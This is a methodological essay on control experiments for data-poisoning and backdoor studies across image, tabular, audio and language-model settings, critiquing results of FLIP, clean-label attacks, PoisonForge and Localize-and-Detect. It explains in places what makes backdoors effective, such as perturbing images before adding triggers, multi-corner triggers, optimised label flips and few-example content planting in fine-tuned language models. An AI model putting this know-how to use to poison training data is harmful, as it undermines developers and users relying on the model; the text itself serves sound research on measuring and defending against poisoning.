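Nassiri and colleagues also planted a backdoor by setting a few features of some context rows to ten standard deviations above average and labelling the rows benign. With 10 such rows out of 2,000, TabPFN classified 95.9% of malicious test rows with the trigger as benign, and TabICL 99.7%. Their control was XGBoost, a conventional tree model, which had an attack success rate of 0% at every budget. But they trained XGBoost on the clean rows, so its result could not show any effect of poisoning. A more useful control would keep the extreme values in the same ten rows but label them "malicious", their true label. This would show whether the model follows the trigger's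 label or just becomes unreliable on such extreme values.

### Why label controls don't work for clean-label poison

For a clean-label attack, a true-label control would repeat the attack, so any difference between the two arms would be due to chance. A label-only control would repeat the unpoisoned baseline. In the running example, it would put the label "cat" on the 500 unaltered photographs of cats, which is the original training set.

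The attacker chooses how to alter the pixels, so the control has to change something about that alteration. There are three main ways to do this.

| Control | What stays the same | What changes | If the ASR stays as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger without perturbation | trigger, labels, number of images | no further pixel changes | the further pixel changes weren't needed |
| Random noise of the same size | images, labels, size of the changes | direction of the changes | any disturbance of that size works |
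| Mismatched target | images, labels, method, size | the target the poison was built for | the poison isn't specific to the target |

### The trigger alone on correctly labelled images

A clean-label backdoor often has two parts, a trigger and a perturbation that makes the images harder to recognise. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) first tested the trigger alone. The experiment stamped a 3 × 3 black-and-white pattern in the corner of CIFAR-10 images that already belonged to the attacker's target class, then trained a network on the resulting data. The attack was largely ineffective with fewer than 300 stamped images. Even with 1,250, a quarter of the class, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes.

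The network can recognise a correctly labelled airplane from the airplane itself, so it gains little by also learning the pattern. Turner and colleagues therefore made the images harder to classify before adding the pattern. In their stronger method, they changed the pixels to raise the loss of a separately trained classifier, but kept the changes small enough that every image they inspected still matched its label. With only 75 such images, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for half of the classes.

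They checked the explanation by tracking the loss on 300 poisoned automobile images during training. With the trigger present, the network fitted these images at least as well as clean ones. When they removed the trigger, the loss on the same images stayed high, so the network was relying on the trigger to classify them correctly.

An earlier version of the study, *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* by Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, shows the sharpest contrast. With 75 poisoned airplane images, the trigger alone had an ASR near 0%, while perturbed images with the same trigger reached over 70%. The higher rate, however, comes from the medium and large perturbations. The medium ones occasionally made an image look mislabelled and the largest visibly distorted it, so the attack was no longer entirely clean-label.

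The same version reports an experiment on dog images that varied the trigger strength from zero upwards. Every non-zero strength gave a substantial ASR with 300 or more poisoned images. At zero strength the images are perturbed but carry no trigger, and the wording implies that this did not succeed. So neither half of the attack worked alone with that number of images.

Turner and colleagues also used a control to explain why putting the trigger in all four corners of an image worked better than putting it in one. When the victim cropped and mirrored images during training, a pattern in one corner almost stopped working, while copies in all four corners gave an ASR above 80% for frogs with 300 or more images. Without cropping and mirroring, four corners did no better than one, so the benefit came mainly from keeping at least one copy visible, rather than from a larger trigger being easier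 to learn.

### How general the failure is

Koffas, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Attacks in Various Domains*, pointed out that only one experiment, on CIFAR-10, supported the claim that a trigger alone fails. They repeated the test using a square of random pixels as the trigger for images, a short string of words for text, and a high-pitched tone for sound.

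The result held in most cases. The attack stayed weak on Fashion-MNIST even with a 12 × 12 pixel trigger, and it failed on recordings of spoken commands with both networks tested. It worked much better on CIFAR-10, where its success grew with the size of the trigger. A 12 × 12 square covers 14% of a CIFAR-10 image, 16 times the area of the pattern used by Turner and colleagues, so this result doesn't really conflict with theirs.

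The text results fit the original explanation fairly well. The trigger worked on IMDB film reviews with at most 200 poisoned examples, but it needed far more on AG News, especially with pretrained word embeddings. Koffas and colleagues suggest that most words in a news article are closely tied to its topic, whereas only a few words in a long film review carry its sentiment. On that view, news articles are easy to classify without the trigger, so the network does not learn to use it, just as it did not learn to use the pattern on the airplanes.

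It is harder to tell how large the exceptions are because Koffas and colleagues report ASR and the loss of clean accuracy, but not an unpoisoned baseline. Their clean models misclassified about 13% to 16% of the film reviews. With only two classes, the ASR would be around that level even without a working backdoor, and possibly higher if the inserted words lean towards one sentiment. Koffas and colleagues also ran each image experiment only twice and always used the same attacker's class.

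The checkerboard trigger of Yang and colleagues is a much stronger exception, because it needed only 20 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images and no further perturbation. Whether a trigger works alone depends on the trigger and the data, so researchers can't assume that the trigger-only arm would fail just because it failed for a small square in 2019. If the arm succeeds, the backdoor is real, but researchers can't attribute it to the perturbation.

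### Random noise of the same size

Attacks on a single photograph have no trigger to isolate. In gradient matching, the attacker optimises the direction of the pixel changes, so the natural control replaces those changes with random ones of equal size on the same 500 cat images. If the model then classifies the dog photograph as "cat" nearly as often, the optimisation contributed little.

Random noise can obey the same limit as the attack and still be smaller. Suppose the attacker may change each colour value by up to 16 levels, and the optimiser pushes most values to that limit. Noise drawn evenly between −16 and 16 has a root-mean-square size of only 16/√3, or about 9 levels, so the control would be weaker than the attack for a reason unrelated to direction. Changing every value by exactly +16 or −16 at random would fix this. Shuffling the optimised changes among the pixels would also work,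 and it keeps their sizes exactly.

Random noise can also have an effect of its own. Turner and colleagues replaced their perturbation with Gaussian noise on images of dogs, then added the trigger. Noise with a low standard deviation improved the attack somewhat, and stronger noise made it much worse. They explain that slight noise makes the dog harder to recognise, so the network relies more on the trigger. Heavy noise removes the dog altogether, so the network learns the trigger only as a weak cue for images with nothing else in them. That cue is outweighed when a clear picture of a cat appears at test time.

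The noise levels they tried included standard deviations of 4 and 8 colour levels. Their optimised perturbation would average about 5.4 levels per colour value if it used its whole allowance (300 divided by the square root of the 3,072 values in an image). The noise was therefore about the right size, though they designed the experiment to explore the mechanism and did not match the two arms exactly.

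The noise must also differ from one image to the next. A single random pattern added to all the cats would be a trigger, because the network could learn that the pattern means "cat". Turner and colleagues saw an extreme form of this when they poisoned all 5,000 images of a class. The network relied entirely on the trigger to recognise the class, and it misclassified the whole class when the trigger was absent. Overall accuracy fell by up to 10 points in the earlier version. This is the general damage an indiscriminate attacker wants, but it doesn't mean that fixed noise could steer one chosen dog towards "cat".

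In the taxonomy by Nassiri and colleagues, a noise control changed the interpretation of some results, though these were for test-time attacks, which leave the training data unchanged. They altered rows that the model had classified correctly, using a substitute model to find the most damaging direction, and measured how often the prediction changed. They then repeated the test with uniform random noise under the same limit.

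On CIC-IDS2017, with a limit of 0.05 standard deviations per feature, the optimised changes beat noise by 35.1 points for TabICL. With a limit of 0.50, the gap was only 0.6 points. Both had high success rates at that limit, so the model was sensitive to changes of that size even when they were random. On the other dataset, N-BaIoT, the gap was 0.1 points at the smaller limit and 51.4 at the larger one.

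XGBoost is a more typical case. On N-BaIoT at the largest limit, the optimised changes altered 64.7% of its predictions and noise altered 26.1%. More than a third of the raw success rate was therefore general fragility, and the remaining 38.6 points are the evidence that the optimised direction matters. This gap may slightly overstate the attack's advantage, since uniform noise is typically smaller than a change at the limit.

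### Poison built for another target

A noise control can show that optimisation matters, but not whether the 500 optimised cat images make the network misclassify only the target dog or dogs in general. The mismatched-target control distinguishes the two. The experimenter builds poison for a second dog with the same cats, pixel limit and number of steps, trains a model on it, and checks how that model classifies the first dog. The ablation by Shafahi and colleagues did not include this control.

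The control needs no extra training if the study already has several targets. Suppose the experimenter has 20 dogs and a separate poisoned model for each. Testing every model on every dog gives 400 results, of which 20 pair a model with its own target and 380 pair a model with another model's target.

If the unpoisoned baseline is 15%, and 15 of the 20 matched pairs (75%) and 57 of the 380 mismatched pairs (15%) succeed, the poison had no visible effect on other dogs, and the whole 60-point gain is specific to the target. If 228 of the mismatched pairs (60%) succeed instead, the matched pairs still gain 60 points over the baseline, but 45 of those points come from an effect on dogs in general.

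The result depends on which other dogs are tested. A poison built for one brown spaniel may well work on another, because the two photographs have similar features and gradients. Testing only near-identical dogs would make the attack look indiscriminate, while testing only very different ones would make it look more precise than it is. Reporting the success rate on mismatched targets by their similarity to the intended target avoids both problems.

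An experimenter can also keep the same dog and change the class that the attack aims for. The comparison poison would then consist of 500 altered truck images, built to make the model classify the dog as "truck", and the experimenter would count how often the model classifies it as "cat". A high count would mean that the poison had made the network less able to recognize the dog, and that the network had then assigned it to the class it already resembled.

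## Label-only and shuffled-label controls

In a classic backdoor, either the altered pixels or the wrong labels could cause the errors counted in the ASR. The label-only control keeps the wrong labels and restores the original pixels. Suppose the attacker in the running example puts a yellow square on 500 training dogs and relabels them "cat". The control model trains on the same 500 dogs, still labelled "cat", without the square. The experimenter then tests both models on the same test dogs, all with the square.

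If the ASR is 95% for the full attack, 12% for the label-only arm and 6% for the unpoisoned baseline, the wrong labels add 6 points on their own, and the square in the training images adds another 83. This split is only approximate, because the wrong labels can push dogs towards "cat" more in the label-only arm than in the full attack. In the full attack, the network can learn to associate the wrong labels with the square and still classify ordinary dogs correctly. Without the square, the wrong labels affect how it classifies dogs in general.

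Khan and Abusaqer's white-square experiment had an unpoisoned arm and several poisoned arms but no label-only arm. At the highest budget, they relabeled about 1,600 images from other classes as 0, roughly tripling the number of images with that label. The small loss of clean accuracy suggests that the labels alone had little effect, but they did not measure that effect separately.

### A backdoor that did not need its trigger

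In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Harrison Dahme trained a small convolutional network on about 9,600 recordings of single vehicles at road junctions in Melbourne. The network's input was a spectrogram of each recording, a picture of how the sound's frequencies change over time. Cars made up 84.4% of the recordings and trucks 2.7%.

Dahme ran a label-flipping attack that relabelled 48 randomly chosen trucks as cars. Dahme also ran a backdoor attack that relabelled 48 trucks as cars and added a white square of 12 × 12 pixels to their spectrograms. The label-flipping attack is therefore a label-only control for the backdoor, although Dahme did not present it as one.

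| Training data | Test trucks | Classified as cars |
|---|---|---|
| No poison | without square | about 0% |
| 48 wrong labels | without square | 95.7% |
| 48 wrong labels and the square | without square | 94.87% |
| 48 wrong labels and the square | with square | 94.87% |

The square added nothing to the attack's success. A rate of 94.87% matches 37 of 39 trucks, and 39 is 15% of the roughly 260 trucks in the data, so one truck is probably worth about 2.6 points in each run, more than the 0.8-point gap between the two attacks. If Dahme had reported only the unpoisoned baseline and the ASR with the square, the backdoor would have looked nearly perfect. Dahme concluded that the attack had turned into plain label flipping, because it had mislabelled about 26% of the roughly 182 training trucks.

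The label-only arm shows that the labels caused the effect, but not whether the effect depended on which examples were mislabeled or which class they were assigned.

### Shuffling labels on purpose

The shuffled-label control comes from the permutation test in statistics. To test whether a treatment works, an analyst measures the gap in outcomes between the treated and untreated groups, then randomly shuffles the group labels many times and remeasures the gap each time. If the real gap is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is a poor explanation for it.

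In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang and colleagues replaced the training labels with random ones and found that neural networks still fitted them easily. On CIFAR-10, the training loss still falls to zero while the test error rises to 90%, the same as guessing among ten classes, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). A poisoning experiment therefore can't compare the attacker's labels with shuffled ones by how well the model fits its training data, because the model is likely to memorise both. Any difference has to show up in the model's output for the attacked inputs.

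Hewitt and Liang brought the idea to language research in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal representations of a language model, for example to find out whether they contain each word's part of speech. A probe can score well by memorising which tag goes with which word. In an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), it simply learns that "walk" goes with "verb". Hewitt and Liang therefore gave every distinct word a random tag, kept that tag wherever the word appeared, and trained the probe on this control task. They defined

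$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Two layers of the language model ELMo had almost the same accuracy on parts of speech but very different selectivity. Researchers still use selectivity, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends it in its review of methods for interpreting neural networks. Selectivity has the same form as the difference in attack success rate (ASR) between an attack and its control.

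Hewitt and Liang assigned a random tag to each word rather than to each occurrence, so the control task still had a consistent rule to learn. A consistent rule also matters in controls for clean-image backdoors, such as one that relabels every cloudy photograph. Scattering the same number of wrong labels over random images removes the attacker's rule but leaves no other rule to learn. A closer control would choose an unrelated feature that is equally common, perhaps a red object, and relabel every image that has it. The model could then learn a rule as consistent as the attacker's that does not depend on clouds.

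Probing researchers have criticised the practice of subtracting a control score. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a simple lookup table would solve the control task for every word it had seen. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when a randomly initialised language model replaced the trained one, so the control measured the representation as well as the probe. Poisoning experiments have a similar problem. If the attack has an ASR of 90% and the shuffled arm has 15%, the effect that produced the shuffled arm's 15% did not necessarily produce 15 of the attack's 90 points.

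For label flipping, the control goes as follows.

1. Build the attack's training set, and count how many examples of each class received each wrong label.
2. Give every example its true label back.
3. Draw new examples at random, in the same numbers from the same classes, and give them the same wrong labels.
4. Train a model with the same recipe and score it on the same attacked inputs.
5. Repeat with new random draws.

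If $b$ of the $B$ shuffled models do at least as well as the attack, the permutation test gives a p-value of $(1+b)/(1+B)$. An attack that beats all 19 shuffled models has a p-value of 1/20, or 0.05.

### The same-label trap

Shuffling the wrong labels among only the examples that the attacker flipped is simpler, but it doesn't change the training set if those labels are all the same. If the attacker relabelled 500 dogs as cats, for example, all 500 are still labelled "cat" after any shuffle. The control would have the same ASR as the attack apart from random variation in training. The experimenter would then conclude that the choice of dogs made no difference, even if the attacker had chosen them perfectly.

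Real attacks come close to this extreme. In the dog-to-cat attack by Dey and Islam, 1,499 of the 1,500 wrong labels are "cat", so shuffling within the flipped set changes at most two labels. Their truck-to-deer attack is more mixed, with 1,297 of its 1,500 flips on truck images and 1,209 labeled "deer". Shuffling would still leave "deer" on about 975 of those 1,209 images, and only about a third of the 1,500 labels would change.

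To avoid the trap, the shuffle has to include examples that the attacker did not change. The table compares five ways of shuffling for an attack that relabels 500 of the 5,000 CIFAR-10 dog images as cats.

| Shuffle | Wrong labels | Number of labels per class | What becomes random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels within the flipped set | 500 | same as the attack | nothing |
| Redraw 500 dogs | 500 | same as the attack | which dogs |
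| Redraw 500 images from all classes except cats | 500 | same for cats, different for dogs | which images and which classes |
| Permute the labels of all dogs and cats | about 5,000 | same as the attack | every dog and cat label |
| Permute the whole training set | about 45,000 | same as the attack | every label |

Drawing a new sample of dog images to mislabel is the best test of whether the attacker's choice of images mattered, because it changes nothing else. Drawing the sample from all classes also tests whether the wrong labels had to be on dogs. The last two designs keep the class totals but add ten to ninety times as many wrong labels as the attack, so a low attack success rate could just mean that the model can no longer recognise anything.

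A random redraw also picks some of the attacker's examples. The expected overlap is 50 for 500 dogs out of 5,000, and about 400 for the 1,416 dogs flipped in the dog-to-cat attack. The control would contain a weaker version of the attack, so its ASR could be too high.

### When a class simply becomes more common

Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples in class A and 1,000 in class B, and an attacker relabels 170 random examples of A as B. B's share of the labels rises from 50% to 58.5% (1,170 of 2,000).

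Now suppose that the recorded features can't distinguish 300 of the A examples from 300 of the B examples. About 51 of the 170 flips fall on these 600 examples, leaving 249 labeled A and 351 labeled B, so 58.5% are again labeled B. A classifier using these features does best by assigning all 600 to B. If the test data are similar, it classifies 30% of the A inputs as B, even though the attacker didn't target any specific input.

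The unpoisoned baseline might not reveal this, because on an even split the clean model could have assigned the whole group to A, giving an ASR of zero. A shuffled-label arm that redraws 170 examples of A would reveal it, because any 170 examples of A would produce the same 30% ASR.

Some of this may have happened in *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (Ajmal, Halunen and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers trained a small quantum circuit with 24 parameters, simulated on an ordinary computer, to separate benign network traffic from traffic that floods a server. They relabelled some of the flood records as benign, then counted how many of the 284 flood records in the test set the model classified as benign. The training pool had 2,000 records, 1,134 of them floods. The benign share in the table is calculated from these counts,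 and false alarms are benign records that the model classified as floods.

| Flood labels flipped | Benign share of labels | ASR | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 (5%) | 46.1% | 0% | 11.1% |
| 113 (10%) | 49.0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| 170 (15%) | 51.8% | 38.7% | 2.8% |

Benign labels become the majority after 135 flips, which falls within the interval where the attack started to work. False alarms fell at each step, and Ajmal and colleagues conclude that the model was shifting towards "benign" in general. But with only three flip rates, the timing could be a coincidence.

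The example of inseparable inputs doesn't fit these data exactly. With 113 flips, the model correctly classified every flood record and 205 of the 216 benign ones, so its four input features could separate nearly all the records. The training process may explain more. Ajmal and colleagues trained each model from five random starting points, and the unpoisoned runs ended with accuracies near either 92% or 75%. With 170 flips, all five runs ended near 76%. The flips may have pushed every run into a poor solution that some clean runs reach anyway. If the clean runs at 75% also miss many floods, then part of the 38.7% isn't due to the poison. The paper doesn't show whether they do, because it reports the ASR only for the run with the best validation accuracy.

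Flipping a different random set of flood records would add little here, since the attacker does not appear to have selected them by their features. Two other controls would be more useful. One would flip 170 labels chosen at random from the whole pool, relabeling about 96 floods as benign and 74 benign records as floods. This would keep the number of wrong labels the same but leave the benign share near 44%. The other would keep every label correct and drop 328 flood records, so that benign records made up 51.8% of the rest. If a model trained on that data also missed 39% of the floods, the change in class proportions alone would account for the result.

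### What a shuffled arm would add to the truck experiment

In the truck experiment, 48 flips hardly changed the overall proportions, because cars already made up 84.4% of the data. They could still have changed the balance among recordings that sound like trucks. Suppose 120 of the training cars sound just like the 182 trucks to the network. Trucks are the majority of this group, so the clean model classifies all of it as trucks. After 48 flips, the group has 134 truck labels and 168 car labels, so the poisoned model classifies all of it as cars. The same reversal would happen with any number of such cars from 87 to 181, about 1.5% to 3% of the training cars.

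This would also explain why overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. The poisoned model would misclassify the trucks but now correctly classify the cars that sound like trucks. A table of errors by class, before and after the attack, would show whether this happened. *Poisoned Acoustics* recommends that operators check such tables but doesn't include one.

Dahme ran an unpoisoned baseline, three flip rates with three random seeds each, and the backdoor. The highest flip rate relabels 192 trucks, more than the 182 reported in the paper as available for training, so at least one of these numbers is wrong. The 96 flips at the middle rate would be just over half of the training trucks, or more than a third of all trucks in the data.

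Because Dahme picked the 48 trucks at random, drawing another 48 trucks would only repeat the attack. A more useful shuffled-label control would put the label "car" on 48 recordings drawn from all five of the rarer classes, so only about eight would be trucks. If the model still classified most test trucks as cars, a few extra "car" labels on any kind of vehicle would be enough. If it didn't, the attack depended on concentrating the wrong labels in one small class.

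Another arm would relabel 48 trucks as bicycles. Dahme attributes the result to there being too few correctly labelled trucks left for the network to learn what a truck sounds like. If so, the model might classify trucks as cars, the most common class, even after training on trucks mislabelled as bicycles. The attacker's choice of "car" would then have contributed little to the 95.7%.

### FLIP: when the choice of labels matters

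Both of these attacks relabelled examples of a chosen class without selecting among them. FLIP selects the examples by optimisation, so relabelling randomly chosen examples becomes a real control. Jha and colleagues, who developed FLIP, wanted a model that classifies trucks as deer whenever a faint wave pattern covers the image.

1. Train *expert* models on a classic backdoor, in which copies of all 5,000 training trucks carry the trigger and the label "deer". Save the parameters at regular intervals.
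2. Start from saved parameters $\theta_k$ and take two separate training steps. One uses the expert's own batch of images and leads to $\theta_{k+1}$. The other uses the same batch with the trigger removed and with adjustable labels, and leads to $\phi_{k+1}$. Adjust the labels to bring the two results closer together.
3. Turn the adjusted labels into ordinary ones, and flip only the examples for which they point most strongly to a wrong class.

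The adjustable labels in the second step are *soft*, which means that they spread probability over the ten classes. The optimisation minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{param}} = \frac{\|\theta_{k+1} - \phi_{k+1}\|^2}{\|\theta_{k+1} - \theta_k\|^2},$$

the squared distance between the two results relative to the length of the expert's own step. If the expert's step moved two parameters from (0, 0) to (3, 4) and the step with clean images moved them to (3, 3), the loss would be 1/25, or 0.04. Like gradient matching, this makes harmless-looking examples imitate the effect of others, but the attacker changes labels instead of pixels.

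For the third step, each training image $x_i$ gets a score

$$s(x_i) = \max_{c \ne y_i} \tilde\ell_{i,c} - \tilde\ell_{i,y_i},$$

where $\tilde\ell_{i,c}$ is the raw value behind the soft label for class $c$, and $y_i$ is the true class. The attacker flips the images with the highest scores, each to its own leading wrong class. Nothing forces the flips onto trucks or towards "deer", which is why some of the flips in Dey and Islam's count involve other classes.

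Jha and colleagues compared FLIP with two simpler rules for choosing which truck images to relabel as deer. One chooses at random, and the other, the inner-product rule, chooses the images whose pixels most resemble the trigger. The table gives the ASR on truck images with the wave pattern, averaged over ten ResNet-32 models trained on CIFAR-10. A model trained with no flipped labels had an ASR of 0.1%.

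| Labels flipped | FLIP | Random trucks | Inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 87.2% | 7.7% | 9.2% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% | 16.2% | 17.9% |
| 1,500 | 99.8% | 23.0% | 32.0% |
| 2,500 | not reported | 42.9% | 51.3% |
| 5,000 | not reported | 94.9% | 94.8% |

With 1,000 flipped labels, 2% of the training set, FLIP's choice of labels raises attack success by about 83 points over the random rule's 16%. All three methods had a clean accuracy of about 91% at that budget, so FLIP's advantage did not come from damaging the model more.

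The random rule is nearly a shuffled-label arm, but it relabels only trucks and only as deer, whereas FLIP also flips some labels in other classes. It also serves as a label-only control for a classic backdoor on the same trucks, because it includes the wrong labels without the trigger.

Jha and colleagues say that the two simpler rules need about ten times as many flips as FLIP to plant a backdoor, but their accuracy figures suggest that the simpler rules never plant one. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 trucks in its training set, so with 5,000 flips both rules relabel every truck and produce the same training set. That would explain why their attack success rates are almost identical. A model trained on that set never sees a truck labelled "truck", so it should classify trucks as deer with or without the wave pattern.

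The smaller budgets look similar. With 1,000 random flips, clean accuracy fell from 92.38% to 90.95%, or 143 more errors among the 10,000 test images. The ASR was 16.2%, meaning that the model classified 162 of the 1,000 triggered test trucks as deer. The extra errors and the triggered trucks classified as deer numbered 67 and 77 at 500 flips, 234 and 230 at 1,500, 474 and 429 at 2,500, and 941 and 949 at 5,000. If most of the extra errors are trucks classified as deer, the model makes this mistake about as often without the trigger as with it.

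Flipping 1,000 labels with FLIP caused 170 extra errors on clean images, but the model classified 994 of the 1,000 triggered trucks as deer. Even if all 170 errors were trucks classified as deer, they would explain only 17 points of the 99.4% attack success rate. At least 82 points therefore depend on the trigger, unless gains in other classes hid further errors on trucks.

The same comparison casts doubt on FLIP's weakest result. With a trigger of three altered pixels, 1,000 flips gave an ASR of 21.2%, compared with 0.0% without poisoning. But those flips also caused 257 extra errors on clean images, more than the 212 triggered trucks classified as deer, so general confusion between trucks and deer could account for the entire ASR. On VGG-19, an older and larger network, the wave pattern had an ASR of 48.0% with 189 extra errors, so at least part of that effect depends on the trigger.

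Other experiments by Jha and colleagues test whether the attack's strength comes from the optimisation. Flipping the images with the highest scores gave a much stronger attack than flipping random ones or those with the lowest scores. When the experts were untrained networks with random parameters, 1,000 flips had an ASR of 12.1%, no better than flipping random trucks. An attacker who knew 20% of the training images reached 15.7%, also about the same as flipping random trucks, and one who knew 40% reached 62.5%.

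### How often researchers run these arms

Shuffled-label arms seem to be rare in poisoning research. A limited search found no study that ran one in full under any name, and FLIP's random rule came closest. Many studies also skip the simpler step of subtracting an unpoisoned baseline. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) acknowledges that its own success rate "grossly over approximates" the attack because it ignores how often a clean model already gives the attacker's label. It adds that this measure seems to be the most common in the literature.

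Computing time is unlikely to be the main reason for omitting a control with redrawn labels, at least for small image models. Jha and colleagues used about 2,595 hours of GPU time for their whole study, and training one victim model took about 40 minutes. Training ten more models with redrawn labels would have taken less than seven hours.

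## Controls in language-model poisoning

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its output is not restricted to a fixed list of classes. Attackers can still flip labels or plant correctly labelled examples, and experimenters still need control arms, but both must first decide what counts as a label.

### What counts as a label

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict each next token in raw text. Every token is the label for the text before it and part of the input for the token after it. A pretraining document can be false or nonsensical, but it can't be mislabelled as a photograph can, because no one assigns it a label.

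Developers then usually fine-tune the model (train it further) on pairs of an instruction and a response, where the response is the label. Many also train it on preferences. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt, and the label records which one they preferred.

Under Fendley and colleagues' test, an example is clean-label if a human labeller would not disagree with its label. This works well for a photograph of a cat, because nearly everybody would give the same label. An instruction to write a poem has many good answers, so a labeller has no reason to reject a poem that mentions Guatemala, even if an attacker planted it. Ten poems that all mention Guatemala would look suspicious, but the test applies to one example at a time.

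In preference data, the difference between label flipping and clean-label poisoning is a matter of degree, because honest annotators often disagree. If 60% of them prefer answer A to answer B, the other 40% would have chosen "B". An attacker who changes "A" to "B" on such pairs is flipping labels, but a single annotator would often accept the result.

### Ten poisoned examples among a thousand

*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on a whole task instead of a single input. The attacker wants the model to mention chosen content, such as "Guatemala", whenever a user asks for a poem, and to behave normally otherwise. The attack uses no trigger. The training set contains 1,000 ordinary examples, 50 from each of 20 tasks, and 10 poisoned ones. None of the ordinary examples comes from the target task, so the only poems in the fine-tuning data are the poisoned ones.

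The poisoned responses are harder to classify as clean-label or not than a plain poem about Guatemala. GPT-4o wrote them, and a second language model rated how naturally the planted content fitted in. But half of the versions plant a fixed word in capital letters, and half include the planted content five times. A human labeller might well object to a poem that mentions GUATEMALA five times.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of responses to 500 new poem titles that contain the planted content. Sun and colleagues tested 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on 16 versions of the attack. The versions differed in the kind of content (a year, an animal, a place or a name), the number of mentions, and whether the attacker planted one fixed word or any member of a category. The average ASR was 38.8%. With the most successful version for each model, 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70%,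 and the highest reached 91.5%. On two story-writing tasks, the average fell to 22.0% and 12.3%.

Selecting the best of 16 results favors those that chance raised. Repeating the experiment with different data on three models changed the typical result by about 5 percentage points. If four versions each had a true attack success rate of 68% and chance moved each result by 5 points, the best of the four would average about 73%. Three of the 11 models had best results between 70% and 74%, so the count of 11 is less reliable than the 38.8% average.

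Before fine-tuning, the models never mentioned the planted content on the other tasks, but the unpoisoned baseline for the attack success rate (ASR) has to come from the target task, where some of the content may appear anyway. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) report in *Localize-and-Detect*, a study of how to find such poison in a finished model, that Llama-3.1-8B already uses the word "birds" in verse. One of their poisoned models had an ASR of 92% for "birds", some of which may be baseline.

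The baseline was low for most of the planted content. Before fine-tuning, the model mentioned a member of the attacked category in at most 3.3% of its responses to the target prompts in the main experiments. In a smaller test with other tasks, though, it wrote one of the planted years in up to 24% of its explanations of health facts.

In *PoisonForge*, attacks with a fixed word worked better when the word was common on the web. "Birds" and "1997" each appear more than 100 million times in a large collection of web text, compared with about 7 million for "Guatemala". Sun and colleagues suggest that a model produces familiar words more easily. A high baseline might also explain part of the effect, because unpoisoned models may use common words more often. Subtracting their rate for each word, as the ASRD does, would separate the two explanations.

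### Spillover

Sun and colleagues also measured spillover, the share of responses on other tasks that contain the planted content, to test whether the poison affects only its target task. This resembles a mismatched-target control, but it varies the task instead of the target. If the model had learned to write "Guatemala" everywhere, spillover would be as high as the attack success rate.

Average spillover was 0.47%, and no version of the attack on any model exceeded 6.6%. Three of the 12 models averaged more than 0.5%, the highest at 1.38%. These figures rule out a general tendency to write the planted word, but an average over many tasks can hide a strong effect on one. The test used 10 prompts from each of 50 other tasks, so a model that mentioned Guatemala in every response on one of those tasks would have a spillover of only 2%.

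*Localize-and-Detect* ran a more detailed test. It fine-tuned 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, with 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples each, and sampled 90 responses on each of 140 other tasks. These tasks all call for open-ended writing, which gave the planted content more room to appear. The last two columns of the table count models.

| Target task | Models | Median ASR | Median rate on other tasks | At least 60% on some other task | Higher on another task than on the target |
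|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verse | 36 | 78.3% | 2.7% | 16 | 3 |
| Dialogue | 36 | 65.0% | 0.3% | 1 | 1 |
| Long story | 36 | 16.7% | 1.1% | 6 | 23 |

As in the first study, the median rates of planted content on other tasks are low, but 23 of the 108 models wrote it in 60% or more of their responses on at least one other task. The model almost never wrote it before fine-tuning, so the poison is the likely cause.

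The long-story attacks are the clearest failures of target alignment. Two of them planted a name that appeared in about 20% of responses on the target task but in about 80% on a different story-writing task. The poison may have affected the other task more because the two tasks are similar and the other one leaves more freedom in what to write. ASR on the target task doesn't measure this effect, so by that metric alone the attacks barely worked.

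The researchers also tested the same target task with reworded instructions. If the model has learned to mention a name in poems, a paraphrased request for a poem should still produce the name. On the dialogue task, 21 of 36 attacks reached an ASR of 60% with either wording. On the verse task, the number fell from 27 to 13 with the reworded instructions, so much of the effect there depended on the wording of the training instruction rather than on the task itself.

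### Which clean model to compare with

A model before fine-tuning is a poor baseline for measuring the effect of poison, because harmless fine-tuning also changes what a model writes. In *Localize-and-Detect*, a model fine-tuned on clean data that included a task of describing tables in sentences used the word "record" in at least 89 of 90 responses on that task, while the model before fine-tuning never used it. If an attacker had chosen "record" as the planted content, a comparison with the original model would have shown an ASR of about 99%, even with no poison in the data.

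The researchers therefore also trained "matched clean models" on the same target-task instructions as the poisoned model, but with the original responses instead of the poisoned ones. This adapts the true-label control to free text, though the original response is only one of many correct ones.

The researchers used matched models fine-tuned on clean data to separate the effect of the poison from that of fine-tuning. They asked a language model to score responses from 0 to 2 for how well they performed the task. On verse, the original model averaged 1.91, and the matched clean models scored 0.81 to 0.89 lower. Each poisoned model scored within 0.10 of its matched clean model, so nearly all of the drop came from fine-tuning rather than the poison. A comparison with the original model alone would have made the poison appear responsible.

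The control can also mislead in the other direction. On the long-story task, poisoned models scored about 0.6 points higher than their matched clean models, but the two groups differed in writing quality as well as in planted content. The clean models had learned from reference texts and ran on until they hit the length limit, while the responses written for the attack were fluent and ended normally. A better control would use the attacker's responses with only the planted content removed.

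The matched clean runs in *Phantom Transfer* gave that study the baseline for its ASR.

### A success criterion fixed in advance

*Localize-and-Detect* also includes an experiment that avoids picking the best result afterwards. The researchers count an attack as successful if at least 60% of responses on the target task contain the planted content. Before seeing any results from the experiment, they required at least four of nine attacks to succeed at one chosen random seed and poison budget, with the successes covering at least two target tasks and two forms of planted content.

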